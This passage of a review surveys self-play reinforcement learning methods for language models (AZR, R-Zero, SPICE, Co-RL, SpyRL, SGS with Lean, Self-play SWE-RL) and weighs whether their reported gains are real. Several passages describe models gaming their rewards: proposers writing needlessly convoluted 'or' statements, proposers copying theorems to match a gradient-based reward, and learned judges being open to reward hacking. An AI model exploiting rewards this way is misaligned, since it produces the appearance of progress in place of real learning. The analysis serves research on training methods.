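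*Exploration vs Exploitation* replies that none of its training datasets appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This doesn't answer the main concern, which is that Qwen had seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, weighs clipping, memorisation and the general strength of the starting model as explanations. It considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

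### Whether these problems affect AZR

Neither *Spurious Rewards* nor *Reasoning or Memorization?* tested AZR. Zhao and colleagues could not have known of either paper when they posted theirs in May 2025, and their main experiments did not include a run with random rewards or a check for memorised test problems. AZR's published scores do provide some indirect evidence.

AZR's gains probably didn't come mostly from helping Qwen recall old answers, because they were nearly as large on a test that Qwen had barely memorised. Starting from plain Qwen2.5-7B, AZR gained 15.0 points on AMC, where the base model could complete a third of the problems from memory, and 13.2 on Minerva, where it could complete almost none. AZR also solved four AIME 2025 problems instead of one, though that test is too short to be strong evidence.

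AZR's results with Llama are also reassuring. Llama-3.1-8B showed little sign of memorisation, and Llama models gained little from random rewards, but AZR doubled Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics average. The increase was only from 3.4 to 6.8 per cent, so most of the case for AZR still depends on its results with Qwen.

Code reasoning is harder to rule out as an explanation. AZR trains entirely on Python, which could strengthen a Qwen model's tendency to reason in code on mathematics problems. That would make the model more useful, but it would explain much of the transfer from coding to mathematics without any new mathematical ability.

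Some of the gain may also come from underestimating the base models. Zhao and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 64.2 per cent on MATH-500 before any reinforcement learning, nearly 15 points above the starting score in *Spurious Rewards*. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that putting questions in Qwen's official chat format sharply lowered its base models' scores. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that several papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, had understated their base models' scores in this way.

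Reinforcement learning can also raise scores by teaching models to put their answers in a marked box, where many grading programs look for them. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) found that this change of format accounted for 82 per cent of the apparent gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, across four pairs of base and trained 7-billion-parameter models. The effect almost disappeared on MATH-500 and another mathematics test without answer choices, where both the base and trained models already boxed nearly all their answers. AZR was not among the models, but most of its mathematics tests also lack answer choices, so boxing probably explains little of its gain.

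Researchers could directly test whether feedback from Python causes AZR's improvement by running AZR with random rewards for both the proposer and the solver. If this version matched ordinary AZR, the feedback would not be responsible. *Spurious Rewards* recommends such control runs, along with tests on several model families. To find out whether AZR adds abilities, researchers would also need to compare AZR with its base model over thousands of attempts at new problems and record which problems each model can solve.

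## Self-play when no program can check the answer

In AZR, a Python interpreter computes the correct answer to every problem. Most questions have no such checker, so a model that sets its own questions needs another way to decide which answers to reward. R-Zero, a system from Tencent's AI laboratory in Seattle and three American universities, has its solver answer each question several times and treats the most common answer as correct.

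### How R-Zero learns from a vote

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of the same base model. One becomes the proposer and the other the solver, and unlike in AZR, the two roles don't share parameters. The proposer writes mathematics questions in ordinary language. Each round has three stages:

1. The proposer practises writing questions. The solver answers each one ten times, and the proposer earns the most when half the answers match the most common one.
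2. The proposer writes 8,000 new questions, and the solver again answers each one ten times. R-Zero keeps a question if three to seven answers match the most common one, which becomes the question's label.
3. The solver trains on these questions, earning 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 for any other.

The proposer's reward is

r_propose = 1 − 2 · |p̂ − 0.5| − repetition penalty

where p̂ is the share of answers that match the most common one, and a negative total counts as 0. Chae and colleagues tried the main part of this formula in AZR, but there it used the share of correct answers. In R-Zero it measures only agreement.

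Voting works well when a model's mistakes are scattered. If four answers out of ten are right and the other six are all different, the right answer wins. Voting fails when more attempts agree on a wrong answer than on the right one. Suppose the proposer asks for the average speed of a driver who goes to a town at 30 km/h and returns by the same road at 60 km/h. The correct answer is 40 km/h, because the outward journey takes twice as long as the return, but it is tempting to average the two speeds and answer 45. If six attempts give 45, three give 40 and one gives 50, R-Zero labels the question with the answer 45. Six matching answers out of ten is within R-Zero's limits, so the question enters the training set, and the proposer receives a reward of 0.8 before any repetition penalty.

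The solver then attempts the question five more times. If it answers 45 three times and 40 twice, the average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Each wrong answer of 45 has an advantage of +0.82 and each correct answer of 40 has an advantage of −1.22, so training makes the mistake more common.

Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, describe this feedback with a simplified model in which all wrong answers count as one. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, K the number of attempts (an odd number), C the number that are right, and η the learning rate. On average, p changes at the rate

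dp/dt = η · p(1 − p) · E[ sign(C − K/2) · √(C(K − C)) / K ]

The sign is +1 when the majority is right and −1 when it is wrong, so p climbs towards 1 if it starts above one half and falls towards 0 if it starts below. Voting therefore strengthens whichever answer the model already prefers. *CoVerRL* (2026) calls this the consensus trap and counters it by training the model to check answers as well as produce them. This improved mathematics results by 4 to 6 per cent over other methods that use no labels.

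R-Zero is especially prone to this problem because it selects questions on which the solver's answers disagree. Hard questions in R-Zero are more likely to have the wrong label, whereas AZR's answers remain reliable even for hard problems. The vote may also split because the question is badly written. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) argues that one solver's uncertainty is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, and rewards the proposer for questions on which several solvers disagree.

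### R-Zero's gains and the accuracy of its labels

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models of three sizes for four rounds. The table gives the models' average scores on seven mathematics tests. It also gives two estimates of how many of the 4-billion-parameter model's labels were right, one made with OpenAI's GPT-4o and the other with Google's Gemini.

| Round | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | Labels right (GPT-4o) | Labels right (Gemini) |
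|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.8 | 32.7 | 42.6 | – | – |
| 1 | 27.4 | 39.2 | 48.1 | 79% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 27.2 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 25.1 | 37.0 | 49.1 | 63% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 25.2 | 38.3 | 46.5 | – | 42.2% |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. The largest model gained 5.5 points in that round and one more point over the next two rounds, then lost 2.6 in the fourth. At its best, it matched the 49.0 scored by a version trained on human-labelled problems. Training on those problems after R-Zero raised the score to 51.3, so the two sources of data can complement each other.

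Training the proposer mattered more than it did in AZR. When the solver practised on questions from an untrained proposer, it kept only about a third of the gain, compared with about four-fifths in AZR. Using separate models for the proposer and solver also helped. A version in which they shared parameters peaked at 47.3 after one round and fell to 43.9 by the fourth. Its labels were already less accurate in the first round, at 63.4 per cent.

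The questions did become harder. The solver from the first round answered 59 per cent of that round's questions correctly, but only 47 per cent of those from the third. Label accuracy also fell, though wrong labels don't fully explain the decline in the models' scores. The 4-billion-parameter model reached its best score in the third round, when fewer than half the labels were right, according to Gemini. The smallest model began to decline after the first round, when about 71 per cent of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues suggest that collapse, the loss of variety that can come from training on self-made data, may be a more basic cause.

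A model trained on bad labels may also improve for reasons unrelated to the information in those labels, as a Qwen model did in *Spurious Rewards*. R-Zero's results are consistent with this concern. Its two OctoThinker models, which derive from Llama, gained only 2 to 3 points in mathematics, while Qwen3 models of similar size gained 5 to 7.

### New questions that repeat old ones

R-Zero's repetition penalty compares only the wording of questions in the same batch. A proposer can avoid it by rephrasing a question or by returning to an old one in a later round. *R-Diverse*, from February 2026, gives examples of both. Three questions from different rounds ask, in slightly different words, how many ways there are to arrange the letters of "MATHEMATICS" with no two vowels together. Another asks how many ways there are to paint ten houses in a row with three colours so that no neighbours match,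 and a similar one has 20 houses and ten colours. The same formula answers both:

k · (k − 1)ⁿ⁻¹

Here k is the number of colours and n the number of houses. A solver that can answer one learns little from the other.

To measure repetition between rounds, the researchers had GPT-4o compare each new question with the three most similar earlier ones. In R-Zero, the share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71 to 84 per cent. The researchers told GPT-4o to count questions that use the same technique as duplicates, and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt, so the percentages are probably too high, but the increase is still informative.

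The R-Diverse system stores past questions and penalises the proposer for repeating them. A coding model first turns each question into a short Python program that solves it, which removes the story and most of the wording. A second model converts the program into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar programs. The penalty depends on how close a new question's embedding is to the nearest old one and to the average of all old ones. R-Diverse also mixes some old questions into the solver's training so that the solver keeps its earlier skills.

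With these changes, the share of duplicates fell from 59 to 53 per cent, and the 4-billion-parameter model improved in each of five rounds, reaching 52.6 in mathematics. R-Zero fell to 42.9 by the fifth round, almost back to its starting score. R-Diverse reached only 49.6 without the memory penalty and 50.5 without the comparison of programs.

R-Diverse still labels questions by majority vote, so its steady improvement suggests that repetition did more damage than wrong labels. But more varied questions may also have produced better labels. Either way, wrong labels can't be the only obstacle to longer self-play, because systems with a reliable verifier can also plateau.

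*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) measured how many topics the proposer covers. Mishra used embeddings to sort about 12,500 problems from MATH, a human-written collection, into 128 clusters of similar problems, then assigned each model-generated question to the nearest cluster.

| Source of questions | Clusters with at least one question | Share of questions in the ten largest clusters |
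|---|---|---|
| Base model | 89 | 61.2% |
| R-Zero | 65 | 79.5% |
| Prism, Mishra's system | 107 | 42.4% |

R-Zero's training left the proposer with a narrower range of questions than the base model. One cluster held 951 questions, nearly all about when one polynomial divides another. One of Mishra's published examples asks for the smallest positive n such that xⁿ + 1 is divisible by x² + x + 1. There is no such n, because the division always leaves a remainder of 2, x + 1 or −x. A Python search would never find an answer, but a vote always produces a most common answer, so R-Zero could still give this question a label.

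Prism gives the proposer a larger reward for questions in neglected clusters:

r_propose = g(p) · (1 + 5 · exp(−n_c / n̄))

The factor g(p) is highest when 75 per cent of the solver's answers agree and drops to 0 below 50 or above 90 per cent. The number n_c is a running count of questions in the cluster, and n̄ is the average count across all clusters. A suitable question earns six times g(p) in a cluster with no questions yet and about 2.8 times g(p) in a cluster of average size. The bonus almost disappears in a cluster with far more questions than average.

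Prism beat R-Zero on all seven mathematics tests, but its advantage is less secure than this suggests. On MATH-500, Prism scored 81.0 and R-Zero scored 79.6, a difference of seven problems. Changing the bonus weight from 5 to 1 or 8 lowered Prism's score below R-Zero's. Mishra says the R-Zero scores come from a rerun under the same conditions, yet they match the published scores to two decimal places. Prism's wider coverage is also partly to be expected, because Prism rewards the proposer for filling the same clusters that Mishra uses to measure coverage.

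Mishra acknowledges that Prism is not strictly free of human data. It doesn't train on human problems, but it uses clusters of them to define which topics count as different. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) uses human problems more directly, by showing the proposer a small set as examples. In Mishra's table, the better version of this method averages 49.1, slightly below R-Zero's 49.9, so a few human examples do not solve the problem by themselves.

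### Taking questions from documents

A model that writes questions from memory can only draw on what it already knows. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a system from Meta, has the proposer write a question and take its answer from a document that the solver can't see. Every question has multiple-choice options or a short answer, so a program can compare the solver's response with the proposer's answer. The proposer gets the highest reward when the solver is right half the time.

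In one published example, the document gives the sizes of the Sun and Moon and explains why they look equally large in a solar eclipse. Early in training, the proposer asked for the Moon's diameter, which the document states. Later it described an alien planet with a moon the size of ours, 374,000 km away, that exactly covers a star the size of the Sun. It asked how far the star was from the planet. The star is about 400 times as wide as the moon, so it must be about 400 times as far away, or roughly 150 million km. The correct option was 149.6 million km, which the document gives as the Sun's real distance.

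The document gives the proposer facts to build on, but the question may still make no sense, or the proposer's answer may be wrong. The documents still appear to help. Across eleven tests of mathematics and general reasoning, SPICE raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 35.8 to 44.9, while R-Zero reached 39.5 and AZR 40.7. In a separate comparison, SPICE reached 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them.

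These results also cast doubt on R-Zero's lead over AZR and suggest that small differences between self-play systems depend on who runs them. Huang and colleagues reported that R-Zero averaged 49.9 on seven mathematics tests and AZR averaged 46.4. When Liu and colleagues ran both systems on the same tests, AZR again averaged 46.4, but R-Zero averaged 45.0.

SPICE reintroduces human text, using 20,000 documents as source material for both the tasks and the reference answers. The choice of documents also affects what the model learns. With mathematical documents alone, the model averaged 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 in general reasoning, compared to 44.4 and 37.0 with general documents alone.

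### Letting different models mark each other's answers

Co-RL also uses a majority vote, but takes it from another model. Two models each attempt the same problem several times, and each earns a reward for answers that match the other's most common answer. The models share no parameters. When there are more than two, each model's answers are compared with the most common answer from one of the others.

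Rewarding each model for matching the other's most common answer could correct the mistake about the driver's speed. If the second model usually gives the correct answer, 40, the first is rewarded for answering 40 instead of 45. But the second would be rewarded for answering 45, so it would get worse while the first improved. The outcome would depend on which model's most common answer changed first. If both models usually answered 45, they would reinforce the mistake just as a single model does.

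Yang and colleagues therefore pair models from different families, which make fewer of the same mistakes. Two models from one family soon agreed on most answers, whereas models from different families kept disagreeing more often. Co-RL raised average scores by 3.0 to 7.9 per cent across seven tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge, and beat the best label-free methods by 0.8 to 2.0 per cent. In longer runs, a model that learned from its own votes eventually collapsed, while Co-RL remained stable.

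*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) supports the case for using different models to check answers. It trained a small model on its own solutions, keeping only those whose answers passed a check. The model's MATH-500 score rose by 1.5 points when the check was its own majority vote, by 4.5 points when it was agreement among other models, and by 5.5 points when it was a comparison with the true answers.

Co-RL needs no reference answers, but people must again supply the tasks. It trains on existing problems from collections such as MATH, with the answers removed. It also needs a second family of models, which depends on its own pretraining text and the work of the people who built it. The benefit of using a second family may be limited if both families learned the same misconception from similar web pages.

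### Summaries and stories

A majority vote requires matching answers, and two good stories almost never match. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the proposer and solver, but learned judges are vulnerable to reward hacking. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead turns writing into a game whose result a program can check.

The SpyRL system borrows from the party game Who Is the Spy? The language model plays all five players. Four receive the same document or story prompt, and the fifth, the spy, receives it with 20 per cent of the text hidden. Each player writes a summary or a story, then reads the others' work and votes on who the spy was. Because the program chose the spy, it can reward correct votes without judging the writing.

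The writers' rewards depend on the votes they receive. If the spy gets m_s votes, a particular other player gets m_j, and those other players average m̄, the rewards are

spy: −β · (m_s − m̄)

other player: (β / 4) · (m_s − m̄) − λ · (m_j − m̄)

The weights β and λ set the strength of each part. Suppose both weights are 1, the spy gets three votes, and one other player gets two. The average m̄ is 0.5, so the spy's reward is −2.5, the wrongly suspected player's is −0.875, and the other three earn 1.125 each. Every player therefore has an incentive to write something that doesn't seem based on incomplete information.

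Two tests addressed whether this also produces good writing. In 100 games with summaries and 100 with stories, GPT-4o generally gave lower rankings to the work of players who received more votes. Ten doctoral students compared stories without knowing which system had written them. On one set of prompts, they preferred SpyRL's stories to the 4-billion-parameter base model's 80 per cent of the time, to R-Zero's 78.5 per cent and to AZR's 74 per cent. Only one student judged each prompt, so the results don't show how often human readers would agree.

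SpyRL also did about as well as a version of the model trained with GPT-4o as its judge, winning 48 to 49 per cent of comparisons and avoiding about $900 in judging costs. It improved summaries of scientific articles too, but summarising a finished article is only a small part of research.

People still supply the material for the game, including government reports to summarise and prompts for stories, and decide how much text to hide. SpyRL needs no reference summaries or separate judge of quality, but the game has to suit the task. Wang and colleagues found that training on the mathematics version made the model worse at writing, and its stories beat the untrained model's only 40.9 per cent of the time. After the model trained on summaries instead, its stories won 59.1 per cent of the time.

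## Longer self-play in formal theorem proving

The proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so if self-play plateaus in formal mathematics, wrong labels can't be the cause. This makes formal mathematics a good setting for testing whether self-play keeps working over long runs. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran a 7-billion-parameter model for about eight million responses. AZR's runs produced fewer than a million, even counting attempts used only to estimate difficulty.

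The paper introducing Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS) argues that earlier methods stall because the proposer drifts towards needlessly complicated problems. SGS adds a third role, the guide, to prevent this. It solved more problems than ordinary reinforcement learning, but the curve the paper fits to its progress predicts that it would also stall, with about a third of the problems unsolved.

### Lean as a training environment

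A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof:

```lean
theorem product_bound (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

The first line states that 2ab is at most a² + b² for all real numbers a and b. The second line proves it from the fact that (a − b)² can't be negative, leaving the remaining algebra to `nlinarith`, a tool from Lean's library. Lean either accepts the proof or reports an error. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) explains that proof checkers of this kind allow no ambiguity, unstated assumptions or missing details. A model therefore can't earn a reward with an argument that merely sounds convincing.

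Training needs no reference proofs. The proposer writes only a statement, with the word `sorry` where the proof would go.

Lean helps the proposer less than Python does in AZR, where running the program guarantees that every valid problem has an answer. A Lean proposer writes only a statement, which may be false. If the solver fails eight times, the statement could be false or just too hard for the solver.

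### Why training stalls

Ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed set of theorems soon runs out of successes to learn from. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) measured this with Isabelle, another proof checker. At one point in training, its model attempted 2.5 million proofs of theorems it had not yet proved, and only 131 were correct.

STP was designed to "self-improve indefinitely without more data". Its proposer takes a theorem that the solver has already proved and writes a variation. For example, it turned the theorem that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² when x is between 0 and 1 into the harder claim that 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every positive whole number n. The solver proved at least 47 per cent of such variations, which gave it far more to learn from. STP eventually proved 28.5 per cent of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large problem collection, compared with a previous best of 13.2 per cent.

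STP trains the proposer on statements that the solver proves in at most a quarter of its attempts. Dong and Ma saw a risk that this would encourage artificially hard statements, so they discarded any statement that was long compared with its shortest proof.

Bailey, Dong, Ma and their colleagues found that the problem gets worse in longer runs. In one example, two proposers started from an unsolved theorem about the sides of a triangle. After 195 rounds, the proposer with a guide wrote a related problem that assumed an order for the side lengths, which is useful because a proof of the original theorem has to treat different orders as separate cases. The one without a guide wrote a convoluted statement that joined several claims with "or".

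A simpler, made-up example shows why such statements earn high rewards. If a, b and c are the sides of a triangle, the statement "a = 2b, or b² = ac, or a + b > c, or c = a + 1" is true, but only because a + b > c holds for every triangle. The solver may waste several attempts on the other claims, which makes the problem look usefully hard, but it learns almost nothing about triangles when it succeeds.

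### Adding a guide

SGS works on a fixed set of 3,323 target theorems. The solver, proposer and guide all start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to write Lean proofs. They don't share parameters. Each round has five steps:

1. **Propose.** For each target that the solver has never proved, the proposer writes a simpler statement that should help to prove it.
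2. **Solve.** The solver attempts every target and every new statement eight times, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. **Guide.** The guide scores each new statement for relevance and clarity.
4. **Train the solver.** The solver trains on its correct proofs, but only for statements that it proved in at most half its attempts.
5. **Train the proposer.** The proposer's reward combines the statement's difficulty with the guide's score.

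The proposer's reward is a product:

r_propose = r_solve · r_guide

If the solver proves a statement in a share s of its attempts, r_solve is 1 − s. It is 0 if the solver never succeeds or if the statement is among the easiest 30 per cent in that round. The guide's score is

r_guide = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

Relevance runs from 0 to 5 and complexity from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the statement includes assumptions that its proof doesn't need, and 0 otherwise. The whole score is 0 if complexity is 3 or 4.

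If the solver proves a statement in two of its eight attempts, and the guide gives it 4 for relevance, 1 for complexity and 0 for redundancy, the reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5, out of a possible 7. A convoluted statement that joins unrelated claims with "or", and that the solver proves once in eight attempts, has an r_solve of 0.875, but its reward is 0 because of its complexity. SGS then rescales the rewards in each round to between 0 and 1.

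The formula penalizes tangled statements more than irrelevant ones. A clear statement with a relevance of only 1 still gets 4 of the guide's 8 points. The proposer's problems stay relevant partly because its prompt contains the target theorem.

### What the longer run achieved

Bailey and colleagues measured the cumulative solve rate, the share of targets that the solver had proved at least once since training began. To estimate where it would level off, they fitted this curve:

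R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

Here C is the number of responses so far, R₀ is the starting solve rate, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches but never reaches. When C equals C_mid, the solve rate is halfway from R₀ to A. The exponent B controls how sharply the curve rises.

For comparison, they ran three kinds of reinforcement learning on the targets alone. The best had solved 1,977 targets, or 59.5 per cent, after four million responses. SGS passed this method's fitted ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds, and SGS's own fitted ceiling was 7 per cent higher. SGS also overtook STP after about one million responses.

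The best comparison method never solved the other 1,346 targets, so it never earned a reward on them. SGS solved almost a tenth of them after eight million responses. Self-set problems can therefore help a model make progress where ordinary RLVR gives it nothing to learn from. The size of the advantage is less certain, because SGS had twice as many responses and this count includes only targets that the comparison method had failed to solve. A second run of that method would probably have solved some of them.

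After 200 rounds and 6.3 million responses, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more targets than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter version did with four attempts at each. This is less surprising given that the small model had by then made 1,600 attempts at each target and trained on the ones it solved. DeepSeek had also trained it on the large model's proofs before SGS began.

Extra attempts alone can make up for much of the difference in model size. The table shows Ren and colleagues' results on miniF2F, a test of school and competition mathematics in Lean.

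| Attempts per problem | 7 billion parameters | 671 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.6% | 61.9% |
| 32 | 75.6% | 82.4% |
| 1,024 | 79.9% | 86.6% |
| 8,192 | 82.0% | 88.9% |

SGS also solved more targets than the same small model did through repeated attempts without training. This comparison is more informative, and it is the pass@k test that Chae and colleagues applied to AZR. Unlike AZR in that test, SGS therefore seems to have extended what its starting model could do, and a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass Lean. But the model trained on these theorems, so the result doesn't establish how well it would prove new ones.

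### Which parts made the difference

Bailey and colleagues also ran SGS with parts removed:

| Version | What happened to the proposer's problems | Targets solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | They stayed about as long and complex as the targets | Fitted ceiling of 67.1% |
| No guide | Over 80% had "or" in the conclusion, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times the length of the targets' | Fitted ceiling of 65.5% |
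| Proposer not trained | The solver soon mastered them | Fewer than without the guide, but more than reinforcement learning alone |
| No guide, and no target in the prompt | They were hard but didn't help with the targets | No more than reinforcement learning alone |

The guide prevented the degenerate problems but only slightly increased the number of targets solved. The ceilings with and without the guide are 1.6 percentage points apart, or about 53 theorems. When the researchers refitted the full system's curve to random halves of its data, the ceiling typically varied by 1.1 per cent, so they advise caution about gaps of that size. The guide's benefit is a little larger than that variation, and the version with the guide was ahead throughout training.

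Showing the proposer an unsolved target seems to matter more. The version without targets or a guide is the closest to AZR, because it rewards the proposer only for difficulty. Its failure suggests that AZR's reward might not be enough in a long training run. However, AZR also shows its proposer examples of past problems, so this isn't a direct test of AZR.

Training the proposer also mattered in SGS, although it had made only a small difference in AZR's much shorter run. An untrained proposer gradually ran out of useful problems as the solver learned to prove everything the proposer tended to write.

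The solver can also cause a plateau. With CISPO, a reinforcement learning method that did well in earlier comparisons, the solver's entropy fell quickly, and the solver ended up proving most statements either every time or never. Neither outcome earns the proposer a reward, so the proposer stopped learning, and the system did no better than CISPO alone. Keeping only correct proofs of harder statements, as in step 4, avoided this.

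*CompassPlay* (2026) tried a different reward for the proposer on the same 3,323 targets. It compares the change that training on a new statement's proof would make to the solver's parameters with the change from a theorem the solver has already proved:

r_propose = (g · g_ref) / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖)

The vectors g and g_ref describe the two changes, and the reward is 1 when they point in the same direction. But the proposer had access to the theorem that g_ref came from, and the easiest way to match g_ref was to copy that theorem with new names. By round 75, near-copies made up 96 per cent of eligible statements.

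Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty almost eliminated the copying. This version solved 2,031 targets in 150 rounds, compared with 2,010 for a reward based only on difficulty. Each version was run only once, so the difference of 21 targets could easily be luck. However, the version with the novelty measure reached 2,010 with 40 per cent less computing.

*CompassPlay* also adds to the doubts about whether AZR learns to propose better problems. In AZR's coding setup, models trained with the ordinary difficulty reward averaged 47.7 per cent in mathematics over three runs, while a single run with no reward for the proposer scored 48.0. Training with the new reward raised the score to 50.4, but that reward compared proposed problems with 32 human-written mathematics problems and their solutions.

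### What people still supply

SGS is far from the zero setting because it starts from a model that had already learned a great deal from human mathematics. DeepSeek trained its provers on competition and textbook-style problems in Lean. It also used a general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, to break hard theorems into smaller steps, then combined V3's reasoning with the finished proofs as examples for the provers to imitate.

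The targets also come from people. Bailey and colleagues took them from a collection described in *Goedel-Prover* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025). Lin and colleagues built it mainly from Numina, a set of 860,000 questions and answers, most of them from school exams, competitions and an online forum for mathematics enthusiasts, though some were synthetic. They trained two language models to translate the questions into Lean and used another to check that the translations were faithful. DeepSeek's training data included problems from the same collection, so the solver may have been trained on some of its targets before SGS began.

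People built Lean and its mathematical library and decided how the guide should judge problems, though they did not have to supply proofs of the targets. Bailey and colleagues watched a long trial run, looked for flaws in the proposer's problems, and rewrote the guide's instructions to penalise them. The guide therefore applies human standards to problems that no person reads. Bailey and colleagues also trained the guide on 2,048 examples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini so that it would follow the required format. They chose the solver's training method and learning rate by comparing results on the targets themselves.

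### What the ceiling means for open-ended learning

Bailey and colleagues wanted a method that would solve every target if it ran for long enough. The fitted ceiling of 67.1 per cent, or about 2,230 targets, suggests that SGS would leave almost 1,100 unsolved however long it ran.

But the formula assumes a ceiling, so fitting it to any run will produce one. The researchers tested how much the estimate changed when they removed data, which doesn't test whether the curve has the right shape. Without the last 30 per cent of the run, the estimated ceiling was 1.6 per cent lower. The estimate rose slightly as training continued, and a longer run might raise it again.

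Some of the remaining targets may also be impossible. Dong and Ma examined 20 LeanWorkbook statements that STP had failed to prove and found that 13 were unprovable, for example because the original question had left out an assumption. Bailey and colleagues took more care to remove such errors. They discarded any problem whose negation another prover could prove, then had GPT-5 mini inspect a sample of 5,000, and it rejected about a third. They kept problems it was unsure about. If half of the 1,100 theorems beyond the ceiling were unprovable, SGS would be on course to solve about 80 per cent of all the provable targets.

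A better guide might also let the solver solve harder problems. The guide in SGS never learns, and Bailey and colleagues expect that the hardest problems will need one that does, because the most helpful kind of practice problem will change as the solver improves. They suggest rewarding the guide for picking practice problems that soon lead to a solution of the target problem. They also expect larger models to do better, but they tested only one size.

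In theory, self-play need not level off. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) treat theorems as a network in which related theorems are linked. They prove that if the network is well connected, a solver and proposer can make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially. That would still not guarantee progress on the theorems people care about, since a solver could prove endless variations on one inequality without getting any closer to proving them.

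## Self-play for software repair and tool use

Self-play for software repair can start from programs that people use, and tests can check the results automatically. WIRED's article *AI Models Are Starting to Learn by Asking Themselves Questions* cited two projects as early signs of interest at large laboratories. One applies self-play to software repair, and the other, Agent0, trains a model to solve problems using Python.

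### One model plants bugs and repairs them

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Meta, the University of Illinois and Carnegie Mellon University. "SWE" stands for software engineering. The system starts from a version of Meta's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model that has not yet undergone reinforcement learning. The model works as an agent, running commands and editing files over many steps before it submits an answer. The proposer and the solver share parameters, as in AZR.

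The proposer works on repositories, the folders that hold a software project's code and usually its tests. A test is a short program that checks whether the code behaves as intended. Each bug goes through six steps:

1. **Explore.** The proposer works out how to run the project's tests and selects a set that passes.
2. **Break.** It removes or changes code in several files so that some of these tests fail.
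3. **Hide.** It deletes or weakens some of the failing tests, in the way that real bugs escape the tests a project already has.
4. **Check.** A program confirms that the tests passed before the change and fail after it. It also restores each changed file by itself, and rejects the bug if this doesn't fix at least one test.
5. **Repair.** The solver receives the broken code and the test lines that the proposer removed, and typically makes eight attempts.
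6. **Mark.** A program restores the original test files and runs the selected tests. The solver earns 1 if they all pass and −1 otherwise.

The solver gets the removed test lines instead of a written description of the bug. In one published example, a single line requires a table of parameters to have 200 rows and 25 columns, and the solver has to work out why the broken program no longer produces a table of that size. The system also erases the project's edit history so that the solver can't look up the original code there. The code left by a failed repair can become a new bug for the solver, similar to the mistakes programmers make while trying to fix something else.

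The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of attempts that succeed:

r_propose = −1 if the bug fails the checks

r_propose = −0.8 if s = 0 or s = 1

r_propose = 1 − 1.8 · s otherwise

For valid bugs, this reward is AZR's multiplied by 1.8 and then lowered by 0.8, so it also favours bugs that the solver repairs about a quarter of the time.

### A bug that teaches little

When Wei and colleagues simply asked the model to introduce a bug, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing `var = 0` with `var = 1`. The same change would break this function, which counts how many marks reach the pass mark:

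```python
def count_passes(marks, pass_mark):
    total = 0
    for m in marks:
        if m >= pass_mark:
            total = total + 1
    return total
```

If `total` starts at 1, every result is one too high, and the solver can repair the function by changing one character, without learning how the rest of the project works. *SWE-Hub* (2026), which describes a system for producing software tasks, gives another example in which `>=` is changed to `<`. The tests fail, so the bug is valid, but the solver can learn little from fixing it.

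Wei and colleagues got better results by telling the proposer to remove large pieces of code for the solver to reconstruct. In the best version, the proposer alternated between removing code and undoing past changes from the project's history, which brought back problems that programmers had fixed.

### Gains on real software issues

Wei and colleagues tested the model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked reports of real software bugs and missing features, and on the 731 public problems in the harder SWE-bench Pro. Self-play raised the score by 10.4 percentage points on Verified, or about 52 more problems solved, and by 7.8 points on Pro, or about 57 more.

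They also trained the same model on human-written issues, with the accompanying tests and the commands to run them. Both versions used the same repositories and settings and trained for 150 steps. The self-play version scored higher on both benchmarks throughout training, even though only the other version had practised on written issues.

This is better evidence for training on self-set problems than AZR's comparison with rival models, because both versions started from the same point. The reported standard error on Verified is about 2 points, so a small lead at any one step could be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't show how self-play would compare with training on a larger collection of human-written issues.

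The exact reward for the proposer mattered little, as in AZR. When the proposer earned the same reward for any valid bug, however hard, the results were almost as good. Training only on bugs saved from earlier self-play runs was worse than letting the model keep making new ones.

### Smaller gains in later experiments

Other researchers have since run their own versions of Self-play SWE-RL as a baseline for newer methods and found smaller gains. In *Socratic-SWE* (2026), Self-play SWE-RL gained 4.4 points on SWE-bench Verified after three rounds and later levelled off. A version of AZR adapted to software gained 2.4 points by the second round, but its score fell in the third.

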